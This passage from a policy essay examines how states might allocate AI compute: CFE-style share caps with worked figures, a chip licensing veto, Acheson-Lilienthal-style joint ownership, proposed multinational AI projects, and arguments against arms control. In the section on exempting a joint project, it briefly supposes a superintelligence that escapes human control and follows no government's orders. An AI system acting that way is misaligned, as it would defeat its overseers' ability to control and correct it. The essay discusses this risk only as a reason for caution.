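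Proponents of a cap mainly worry that a state with better AI could use it to extend its lead, by improving its AI faster and speeding up other technologies. Rivals might soon be unable to catch up, and the leader's new weapons might eventually undermine their nuclear deterrents. Governments that expected this would have a reason to attack the leader's programme early or to take more risks with their own. This danger would remain even if an agreement had dealt with the risk of losing control of AI systems.

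Aarne and Petrie list seven guarantees that could preserve a balance, and states could combine them. Three are caps. States could limit what goes into each model (such as its size or the FLOP used to train it), the total compute in data centres, or what models can do, as measured by tests.

Each cap on models leaves a gap that a cap on total compute would help close. A state with a large surplus of chips could stay within a limit on training and use the surplus to run AI systems that search for better algorithms. If all states had equally able models, the one with the most compute could still use them on a larger scale and gain economic and military benefits. Limits on ability would also depend on tests that a determined government could not cheat, and such tests would be very hard to design. Total compute is simpler to cap. Aarne and Petrie think good tracking of the chip supply chain would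 be enough, and the chips would need no special device.

The other four guarantees do not limit compute. Leading states could share their best models with the others, or all advanced development could take place in a joint international project. States could agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size, so that none could turn a lead in AI into a huge fleet of drones. They could also adopt a mutual veto.

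In the simplest form of veto, AI chips would need an operating licence, and each group of states could disable much of the others' compute through the licensing system. A narrower version would let states block only new kinds of training run or much wider use of existing models. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. Its purpose would be to give weaker states bargaining power to ask the leaders to slow down or share their technology. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, though a veto would involve less destruction.

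A veto could protect a weaker state without moving any chips. The United States could keep its present share, but China could switch off a large part of it. If both sides used the veto fully, the United States would lose far more compute than China, so the threat might work. A veto would also be harder to abandon than the CFE Treaty, which Russia could stop observing just by announcing that it would. If chips accepted new rules only when all or most of the parties had approved them, a government could leave only gradually, by making new chips without the device.

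The veto's weakness is that states would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that designed the licensing mechanism could leave a hidden flaw and use it to restrict a rival's chips in unexpected ways. Large stocks of existing chips without the device would also need separate controls, whereas a cap on total compute could start with the chips that exist today.

The leading states would lose the most under all these guarantees. Aarne and Petrie call the guarantees "a big ask" because the leaders would have to give up a major technological advantage or share it. They expect leading states to prefer what they call sovereignty guarantees. Under these, a state would promise that its AI would not threaten other countries, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents, but would otherwise keep its lead.

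Weaker states have good reason to doubt such a promise. Missile defence is a known technology that a treaty can restrict, but AI research might produce threats to nuclear weapons that nobody has imagined. To verify that a state was not working on any of them, inspectors might eventually have to monitor its whole research system. By the time such a threat appeared, weaker states could be so far behind that they had little power to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that weaker states may prefer to press for a balance of power early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

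This argument about timing is persuasive for a country in China's position, but it gives the United States little reason to agree. Gorbachev accepted a cap partly because tanks were expensive and he wanted fewer of them, whereas American companies want more AI chips than they can buy. The United States would probably need another reason, such as a belief that the race was dangerous enough to justify losing its lead, or a credible threat from weaker states.

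### What a one-third cap would require

Aarne and Petrie describe a cap on total compute but do not say what fraction any one state could hold. The calculation here applies the CFE Treaty's fraction of one third to AI chips to illustrate how such a rule would work. None of the proposals described so far contains that rule.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. On Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026, the United States has 72 of them, China has 10 and all other countries have 18. Let H be what the largest holder has, R what everyone else has together, and c the cap as a fraction of the total. The largest holder complies if

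H ≤ c × (H + R), or equivalently H ≤ R × c / (1 − c).

A cap of one third would limit any state, including the United States, to half as much AI computing power as the rest of the world combined.

If the parties relied on cuts alone, the United States would have to give up 58 of its 72 units, or 81 per cent, leaving it with 14. The rest of the world would keep its 28 units, including China's 10, and the world total would fall to 42. This assumes that no other country holds more than 14 of the remaining 18 units. If those countries counted as one bloc, their 18 units would also exceed the cap. Three holders can each stay within a third of the total only if they hold equal amounts, so the United States and the bloc would each have to come down to China's level of 10, and the world total would be 30.

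Alternatively, the United States could keep all 72 of its units while other countries added more. Its share would fall to a third once the total reached 216. The rest of the world would then have 144 units, about five times its present 28. China could hold no more than 72 of those, so the remaining countries, which have 18 today, would need at least 72.

A different fraction would change these results considerably. In the table, the 18 units again belong to many separate countries, none of which exceeds the cap.

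| Cap on any one state | Fewest states that could hold all the compute | US holdings if the parties only cut | World total needed if the United States does not cut | Compute of all other states, relative to a state at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 28 | 144 | Equal |
| One third | 3 | 14 | 216 | Twice as much |
| One quarter | 4 | 9 | 288 | Three times as much |

The last column contains the strongest argument for a low cap. If a state at the one-third limit broke the agreement, the other parties would together have at least twice its compute, enough to match whatever it did with its chips and keep as much again in reserve. Under a cap of one half, they could only just match it. This advantage depends on the other parties acting together, but at the one-third limit two of them might be rivals with no wish to cooperate.

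A low cap is also feasible only if there are enough large holders of compute. If the United States and China each had exactly a third of the world's compute, other countries would have to hold the remaining third, but today they hold only 18 per cent. If an agreement counted only American and Chinese chips, the lowest possible cap would be one half, and both countries could meet it only by holding equal amounts. To set a lower cap, a coalition that began with those two countries, as in the MIRI draft, would have to bring in a third major holder or include outsiders' chips in the total.

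Growth could lower the United States' share quickly without taking away any compute it already had. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's figures, and every new chip went to other countries, the total would rise from 100 to 216 in about ten months. During that time, American companies would have to stop adding chips at home, and other countries would need enough data centres and electricity to use all the new ones. Each country's stock would also need to be measured again at the end, since chips wear out and newer ones are faster.

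This route would disappoint anyone who wanted an agreement to reduce the amount of AI in the world. It makes the shares more equal by allowing total computing power to more than double, and inspectors would also have to track more chips in more countries. A cap could be combined with a limit on the total, but then at least one state would have to make cuts.

### Problems that tanks did not pose

The CFE Treaty turned its fractions into fixed numbers, so a state with 13,300 tanks complied whatever its neighbours did. If the treaty had required each state to stay below a third of the tanks in existence at any given time, a state could have broken it just because others scrapped theirs.

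Fixed numbers work badly for a stock that grows as fast as AI chips. If the parties limited each state to 72 units when the world had 216, the limit would start at a third of the total. If the total then grew 2.6-fold in a year, the same limit would fall to 13 per cent of it. States would then have to renegotiate or stop growing. An agreement that froze the world's total could use fixed numbers, as the treaty did. An agreement that allowed growth would need regular recounts and a grace period for states that exceeded the limit because others had shrunk.

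The timetable would also have to be much shorter. Governments had 40 months to scrap their tanks, and in that time a stock growing 2.6-fold a year would become 24 times as large. A state could meet its first target and still have a larger absolute lead than when it started.

Geography also made the treaty easier to negotiate. It did not count weapons beyond the Urals or those that the United States kept at home. The Soviet Union moved some equipment out of the treaty area before signing, as the Tashkent agreement acknowledges. A cap on compute could not exempt any region, because a data centre in Siberia or Nevada can train a model as well as one in Europe. Under such a cap, the United States could not accept a low limit in one place while keeping its main stock in another.

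The most serious problem, which Russia raised in 1996, is that a cap on each state's share does not limit an alliance's combined share. Suppose the United States keeps its 72 units, China stays at 10, and American allies receive all the new chips until they have 134 between them. If no ally has more than 72, every state complies with a cap of one third, yet the United States and its allies have 206 of the 216 units, or 95 per cent. Chinese officials would hardly regard that as a balance of power, especially if the allies' chips belonged to American companies or could be used from the United States.

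The 1990 treaty dealt with this by setting equal totals for the two alliances as well as a limit for each state. A compute agreement could do the same, for instance by limiting any alliance to half the total. Such a limit would have the drawback that NATO saw in the Russian proposal. Whenever a country with many chips joined an alliance, the other members might have to give some up. Negotiators would also need to decide which countries to count together. A joint military command was a clear test for NATO, but it would miss a country that rented most of its chips to American firms without being a formal ally.

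A cap on single states would still prevent one government from acting alone with most of the world's compute. It would offer very little to a state that worries mainly about being outnumbered by a hostile coalition.

### The nearest rules so far

The United States has already limited how much compute certain countries and companies could have in particular places, although it did so to protect its own lead. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden presidency, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of AI chips. It placed few restrictions on 18 close allies and kept the existing barriers against China. Most other countries each received an allowance for 2025 to 2027 equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could build more there.

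A large cloud company could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. Companies headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least 50 per cent there.

The 7 per cent limit applied to each company's chips rather than to a country's share of the total, so several companies could each place 7 per cent in the same country. If the five American companies that owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 had all done so, that country would have hosted about 5 per cent of the world's total, roughly as much as the European Union had. The requirement to keep half at home set a minimum for the United States' share, whereas a CFE-type rule would have set a maximum.

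The framework never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. That same week, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country.

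An annual quota like this limits how fast a country can build up compute, but not the country's share of the world total. The reported agreement also left most of the chips with American companies, so the Emirates would have hosted much more computing power than Emirati firms controlled. This gave Washington a way to expand abroad while keeping control of the hardware.

The framework suggests that governments could write a share cap in workable terms. American officials had chosen a unit of computing power, set allowances by country and worked out percentages for companies that operate in many places. They needed no one else's consent because the limits applied to exports that the United States controlled. A cap like the one in the 1990 treaty would require other governments to agree on the numbers and the United States to accept a limit on chips it had not exported.

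## The case for jointly owned sites spread among states

A share cap would leave each government in control of its own chips. States could instead own the chips jointly and spread them among several countries, so that no host state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, makes the clearest case for such an arrangement, though for nuclear plants rather than chips. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible, but most of the ideas came from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

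Only the United States had atomic bombs then. The consultants expected its position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and they wanted an international system to replace the American monopoly before other countries built their own bombs.

### Why the consultants preferred ownership to inspection

The consultants thought that if each country ran its own nuclear plants, inspections would fail to stop countries making bombs. Most of the steps that produce nuclear fuel for peaceful uses also produce material for weapons, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes their other objections. The system would need a very large number of foreign inspectors, good scientists would not want to do police work, and countries that suspected one another would be tempted to start secret programmes anyway.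 In early 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise advised that even inspections that were 99 per cent effective would be no guarantee, and that no great power was likely to trust the reports of another country's inspectors.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* traced the difficulty of controlling atomic energy to national rivalry. Without that rivalry, it argued, the problem of control would become "both hopeful and manageable". It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium. The authority would also run the mines, refineries, uranium separation plants and large reactors that make plutonium. Nobody else could lawfully do any of this.

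Sole ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains, it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to find out whether a lawful one is breaking the rules. A government that opened its own uranium mine would violate the agreement whatever it meant to do with the ore.

Governments and companies would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe, such as small research reactors and, eventually, some power stations. The Authority would license these reactors and lease fuel to their operators. The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands, because letting one body control everything might seem too great a sacrifice for security.

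### The argument for a strategic balance

In 1946 the important plants were all in the United States, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, so a new owner alone would not have reassured other countries much. Other governments could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. The consultants therefore wanted the Authority's founding charter to include a plan for placing plants and stockpiles in different countries, to maintain a "strategic balance" among them. The balance had to survive even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

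They conceded that the Authority could never defend a plant by force against the country around it, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. Other countries would be safe because they would have similar plants and stockpiles within their own borders. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain nothing that the others could not also get.

Seizure would also be unmistakable. A government could deny secretly diverting a little fuel from its own reactor, or call it an accounting error, but it could not explain away the occupation of an international plant. The consultants thought this mattered for public opinion and wanted danger signals to be "clear, simple, and vivid".

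Finally, other countries would have time to respond. The consultants estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough atomic weapons to influence the outcome of a war. (A state that seized a working data centre could use its chips far sooner.)

During that year, the other host states would presumably respond to the first seizure by taking over the Authority's plants on their own soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expects this of the United States, which would have time to prepare for atomic war if it took over the facilities within its reach. Joint ownership would end, but the former partners would enter the arms race from roughly equal positions, so each would have less reason to start it.

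How well this works depends on the number of hosts and their relations with one another. If the Authority divided its plants equally among four states, one that seized its plants would have a quarter of the total and the other three would have the rest. But if two allied states acted together, they would have half. Russia found the same weakness in the one-third limit on conventional weapons. Countries without a plant would be even worse off, because they would have nothing to take over and would have to rely on a friendly host.

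### Making a seized plant less useful

Besides spreading plants among states, the consultants wanted the Authority to keep its stocks of bomb material as small as economics and engineering allowed, and to choose plant designs that were hard to convert to military use. Where possible it would store material at low concentrations or "denature" it, contaminating it so that it would still work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. These measures supported the estimate that a government would need a year or more to make bombs after a seizure. If the Authority had kept large stocks of pure plutonium in every host state, a government that seized its local stock could have made bombs much sooner.

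Denaturing turned out to be the weakest part of the plan. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, warned in 1946 that the public seemed to have overestimated it. Wu observed a quarter-century later that nobody had yet shown it worked in practice. The nearest equivalent for AI is the slower cabling in the MIRI draft, which a state that took over the building could replace.

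Placing plants for strategic reasons would also have had an economic drawback, because the large reactors would produce electricity as a by-product and some countries needed it more than others. The consultants insisted that strategy should decide which countries received these reactors, though each host could choose the site within its borders and use the power as it liked. Countries could bid against one another for the safer power stations. Strategy and economics would conflict less for AI, because people can use a data centre from another continent, so a country without one could still have its share of the computing. The owners might still have to pay more for electricity in a strategically suitable location.

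### What became of the plan

The plan would have established a strategic balance last. The Authority would first have taken control of raw materials, and the United States would have transferred its plants, stockpiles and bombs later, on a timetable that governments had yet to negotiate. Throughout the transition the United States would have kept at least its existing facilities on its own soil, and the consultants noted that this would leave it in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

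Acheson's committee had insisted on these stages, according to Wu. One member, the presidential science adviser Vannevar Bush, argued that giving up the American atomic monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviets militarily superior, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Lilienthal's board had preferred not to discuss stages because it thought doing so would imply distrust of other countries. From Moscow's point of view, the sequence meant opening Soviet territory to foreign geologists and surrendering Soviet uranium while only the United States had atomic bombs.

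Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but made two important changes. He wanted to stop Security Council members from vetoing the punishment of violators. He also weakened the Authority's claim to the mines, after his advisers and American mining executives objected to international ownership, by giving it "dominion" over raw materials, with different forms of control in different places.

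The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. Governments would first agree to ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months, and set up a system of control afterwards. He defended the veto and said that the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet Union later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but it would not allow inspectors to live in the country permanently.

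The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless spent three years working out the details. Its second report, in September 1947, proposed that the treaty itself set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles, so that no location had a larger share than others and a seizure would give an aggressor no military advantage. The Authority would have no power to set this policy, because the distribution affected world security. These principles amounted to national quotas for jointly owned plants, although governments would still have had to negotiate the figures. Ten of the Commission's twelve members approved the report, the Soviet Union voted against it, and Poland abstained.

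In November 1948 the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. According to a later United Nations document, the Assembly also rejected a Soviet proposal by 40 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions. That proposal called for two treaties to take effect at the same time, one banning atomic weapons and the other controlling atomic energy. By then the Soviet Union no longer insisted that the ban come first, but the two sides still had major disagreements over ownership and inspection.

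Canada, China, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union tried again in private. The United Nations' *Consultations of the six permanent members* (1949) records their first ten meetings, which began on 9 August 1949 at Lake Success, New York. On 23 September President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device, and in November the General Assembly suspended the Commission's work.

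American leaders disagreed about how long their monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. In 1945 Vannevar Bush and the Harvard president James Conant correctly estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought twenty years more likely. Those who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry into an agreement that would share American knowledge and plants.

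The plan failed for reasons other than the siting argument. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign ownership of plants and raw materials on its territory, however they were distributed, and it could not agree with the United States on who should give up what first. An AI agreement would also begin with the United States ahead. But the Soviet Union had no bombs in 1946, whereas China already has AI chips and makes some of its own, so Chinese negotiators would have something to trade from the start.

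Private ownership would be a larger obstacle than in 1946. The US government owned the main nuclear plants then, but the mining companies still persuaded Baruch to retreat. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, which would have cost roughly $465 billion at the H100's 2025 price of about $31,000, though newer chips supply the same compute for less. An international authority could avoid most of this cost by leaving existing chips with their owners and buying only new ones, but it would then start with a small share of the world's compute.

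### Proposals for a shared AI project

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and prohibit all other advanced development, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The three set aside whether governments would agree to such a ban.

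Like the 1946 plan, MAGIC would give one body the exclusive right to do the dangerous work. Any other organisation that began a large training run would be in violation, whatever its purpose. The consortium would control the compute for advanced development and exclude private laboratories and non-member governments. But if it built a single secure campus, one host state would have the world's most advanced AI within reach of its police. To recreate the strategic balance, the consortium would need several campuses of similar size in countries that do not trust one another.

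Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a narrower project in 2025. The United States would lead a partnership of allied governments and private companies, which would carry out the largest training runs together. One reason to combine is cost, since Belfield expects a leading training run to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion by 2028 and up to $100 billion by 2030. Governments and firms would share control of the compute, most of which would presumably be in the United States and allied countries. China would not be a member. Belfield also suggested an agreement under which states could import advanced chips only if they had certified rules for frontier AI, which would give states outside the partnership some way to obtain hardware.

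This would be joint ownership without dispersal in the 1946 sense. The partners would include the United States, which already has most of the world's compute, and its allies would gain a say in how the project used that compute. The Chinese government could see a well-organised American alliance with a common AI programme as more threatening than several competing American companies.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that excludes the United States and China. Its 29 contributors include researchers from Oxford's AI governance initiative and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They write for "AI bridge powers", their term for countries with considerable talent, data and computing infrastructure but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. In their view, such a country must now either depend on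 American or Chinese systems or fall behind. If it buys a foreign model, the supplier can withdraw it, degrade it or copy the data that passes through it. A national champion would protect the country better, but it would be expensive and probably still lag behind.

Much of the partnership's compute would come from machines that its members already own or plan to build. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each by 2027. Members could contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and receive rights to the resulting models in return. Researchers would work together at a few core facilities, which would be linked to other data centres. The partnership would rely as little as possible on compute that is foreign-owned or located in non-member countries.

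The scale is modest compared with that of the leaders. Abecassis and colleagues count 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The five planned gigafactories would have at least half a million H100-class chips in total, equal to about 3 per cent of the world's compute in January 2026. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to more than $20 billion in 2028, roughly what the European Union has committed to all its machines. They counter that the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek came close to the frontier with much less money than the leaders, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They admit that the partnership would still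 need American chips, so Washington could slow it by refusing to sell them.

The partnership's members would face the problem of host states on a smaller scale. There would be fewer core facilities than member countries, in order to bring together a critical mass of talent. A member without a facility would depend on the members that had one, much as it now depends on American cloud companies. Abecassis and colleagues expect that a group of states with differing interests would find it harder to withhold technology than a single state would. That is plausible while the partnership lasts, but it offers little protection against a host that leaves and keeps the machines.

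The partnership could help supply the third large holding of compute that a one-third cap would require. However, it aims to reach the frontier, or at least keep close to it, rather than to limit AI. Without an agreement, the two leaders might treat it as another competitor. Neither this blueprint nor Belfield's partnership would put jointly owned sites in both the United States and China, where a strategic balance would matter most.

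### Whether a joint project should be exempt from the limits

MAGIC depends on exempting its consortium from a halt that would bind everyone else, whereas the MIRI draft would hold a joint project to the same training limit as everyone else. Both approaches could use the same inspectors and chip register, but the chips would serve entirely different purposes.

One argument for an exemption is that governments might keep to a ban longer if they expected to share in the results of a lawful project. A state that gives up advanced AI and receives nothing in return has a constant reason to cheat. A single project would also have no rivals, so its managers could pause for a year after a worrying test without falling behind.

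Another argument comes from the 1946 consultants, who wanted their Authority to do research on atomic explosives because only the best-informed body could tell where the line between safe and dangerous activities lay and when a discovery had moved it. The inspectors of an AI agreement would similarly need to find out how much more capable a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP becomes as algorithms improve. The Soviet Union questioned the consultants' reasoning, and Wu lists the Authority's right to research atomic weapons among the points still unresolved in 1947.

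Critics of an exemption reply that an unsafe system is unsafe whoever builds it. The book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same objection. Joint ownership determines which governments give the orders. That does not help if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human aims, because the danger is that the system will not follow orders from any government.

The nuclear comparison fails here. Plutonium in an international store is not a weapon until a government or a thief makes a bomb from it, so the consultants could concentrate on who might take it. MIRI believes a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe even while its lawful owners were in charge and every host state was keeping its promises. If so, spreading the project among four countries would mean the accident could happen in any of the four.

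An exempt project could also weaken the limits on everyone else. Its researchers would discover more efficient ways to train models, and some of those methods would leak or leave with departing staff. Violators could then achieve more with a small hidden cluster. Strict secrecy would reduce this risk but would also make it harder for member governments to check what their own project was doing.

Supporters and critics mostly differ over what makes advanced AI dangerous. A joint project removes competitors, so people who think the main cause is haste will want one. Those who think the main cause is ignorance will want to wait until the science is better, and will see no reason to let an international laboratory go first. The second position seems stronger for systems that might escape human control, because having no rivals gives researchers more time but does not help them judge when they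 have learned enough.

Under a compromise, the joint project would at first stay below the common limit and work on safety research and on measuring what models of a given size can do. The parties could then raise the limit for that project alone if all of them consented. They would need to decide in advance what evidence would justify a larger run. Otherwise the governments would make that decision after paying for the project for years, when they were impatient for results.

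## The case against any agreed allocation

Monitored sites, share caps and joint ownership all require rival governments to agree on who may hold AI chips and where. Some analysts think governments should not seek such an agreement. Some of them want democracies to build and keep a lead, others want the United States to deny the technology to China, and others expect the threat of sabotage to restrain everyone without a treaty.

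### The argument for a democratic lead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, want democracies to host most of the world's AI compute. A government can tax and inspect data centres on its soil, and it has a say in how companies use them. A country that relies on foreign data centres could lose access in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc with a meaningful share of the world's compute to OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think even a bloc with a single-digit percentage share could do real damage if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

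Opponents of an agreed allocation also expect authoritarian governments to use AI badly. Such governments have always needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and strong armies, which may become rivals for power. AI could make rulers less dependent on both and make surveillance cheaper. Accidents would be more likely because officials in these systems hide bad news, a habit that contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. A close race would also push democracies to neglect safety. On this view, democracies need a large enough lead to take care, though not a monopoly.

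Much of the paper is about what decides where companies build. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years in ten countries. Among the outside factors they considered, "time to power", or how soon the chips can start running, mattered most. The table gives their estimates for a site in the United States with a total value of about $10 billion.

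| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Cheap land and labour make little difference, since chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 per cent of the capital cost and are priced similarly everywhere. A large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The Emirates and the United States therefore rank first and second, and Germany ranks last. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.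 The researchers call these results tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

One route to a one-third cap sends every new chip to other countries for about ten months. Unless those countries already had data centres under construction, they would have to wait two or three years for somewhere to install the chips.

The ranking is also awkward for a democratic coalition, because the country in first place is not a democracy. The researchers warn against relying on the Gulf. Its governments have close ties to China, Iran attacked data centres there in March 2026, and the Gulf states together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The United States can't host all the compute either, because its grid is short of capacity and local opposition is growing. The researchers propose a loose network of allies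 that speed up permits and grid connections and favour one another in trade and investment. Export rules could also steer chips towards members, as the Biden administration's diffusion framework did, but on terms negotiated with allies. This would still be an agreed allocation of compute, but China would not be a party to the agreement.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give the best answer to the argument for a lead, although they argue against racing in general. They say that a state that races might be overtaken, might provoke a war, or might lose control of the system it builds. A rival that expected AI to defeat its nuclear deterrent could be quick to attack in a crisis, even if that expectation was wrong. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United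 States to avoid provoking it into doing so. The American nuclear monopoly is a discouraging precedent. It lasted four years, and as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes, the race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues could reply that they want to change who is ahead, not to speed up AI as a whole. That is plausible. Chip production currently limits growth, so faster permits in democracies would mostly change where the chips go. But a lead reduces pressure on the leader by increasing it on whoever is behind. It makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety and the follower doesn't respond by taking greater risks.

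They accept most of what an agreement would need. They describe compute as a physical resource whose location and ownership governments can track and control, and they think hosting it brings power. They would object to a share cap because of who gets the chips. The MIRI draft might trouble them less on that point because it would leave the American share intact, but it would prevent the United States from using that share to train better models.

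### Why arms control may not suit AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a more hostile argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They attribute rivalry over AI to incompatible political aims. In their view, China wants a different world order from the United States, and a technology treaty would not change that.

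They believe China wants AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would let Chinese ones evade the rules. The second is that it is behind in advanced models and hardware, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear agreements.

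The technical part of the argument is that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Dodge and Hochberg add that states compete through computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which they think inspectors could limit. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and that the ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of them.)

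Opponents also distrust shared technology. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use, and some of the knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This is a fair warning about sharing AI chips widely. It applies less to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which would have kept the dangerous work with an international authority instead of helping governments do it themselves.

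Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as much of the technology as possible, including chips, factory equipment, software, skilled people and access to cloud computing. They cite estimates that the West's control of key supplies could last another five to ten years. They also want American developers to go as fast as they can. One clear advantage of export controls over a treaty is that they don't depend on China keeping its word.

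Supporters of an agreement would answer that it could count chips instead of AI systems. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, admit that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will do, so it suggests drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. An inspector who finds 100,000 chips in a building can tell that the owner has exceeded a limit of 50,000 without knowing what the chips are used for.

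A country that scraps tanks under a treaty loses only military strength, but one that gives up chips also loses computing for its hospitals, banks and laboratories. No limit on hardware could remove only the military uses. The MIRI draft reduces this loss by letting people keep using existing models, but a strict share cap could still cut useful computing deeply.

Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing on enforcement. They cite evasion of export controls as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers with Nvidia chips were going, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. But those cases are equally evidence against the policy Dodge and Hochberg recommend. They want to control even "the chips already in the wild",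 which requires governments to find out where those chips are. They also call hardware the most visible of the inputs, and other analysts give a similar reason for basing an agreement on it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes a milder position. R Street welcomes talks with China and a channel for crises, which is roughly what the American and Chinese governments have now, but opposes binding limits. It fears that a party could leave an agreement after its rivals had planned around the limits, or stay in and cheat. As an example of secret cheating, it cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built a huge biological weapons programme.

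The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an example of an agreement that a member openly left. Much like a share cap, it allocated battleship and battlecruiser tonnage among its members. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, so no state was allowed more than 31 per cent of the total. The R Street Institute argues that the treaty seemed to work for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction. By then the other parties had organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted, so the treaty favoured the party most willing to abandon it.

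The outline is right, but the record of the Washington Naval Treaty only partly supports the conclusion. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. Under Article XXIII, one party's notice ended the treaty for all, so Japan's departure did not leave the others bound. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited the size of ships and guns, but it had an escape clause, which they used in 1938 to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The treaties were also not the main reason the US Navy was short of ships. Congress had paid for fewer ships than the treaties allowed, and did not authorise the navy to build up to the limits until March 1934.

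Other parts of the record support R Street's case. Japan built heavy cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit while reporting that they complied, and there were no inspectors to catch it. The treaty also had a rule about location, Article XIX, which stopped the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam. Japan captured both in the first months of the Pacific war.

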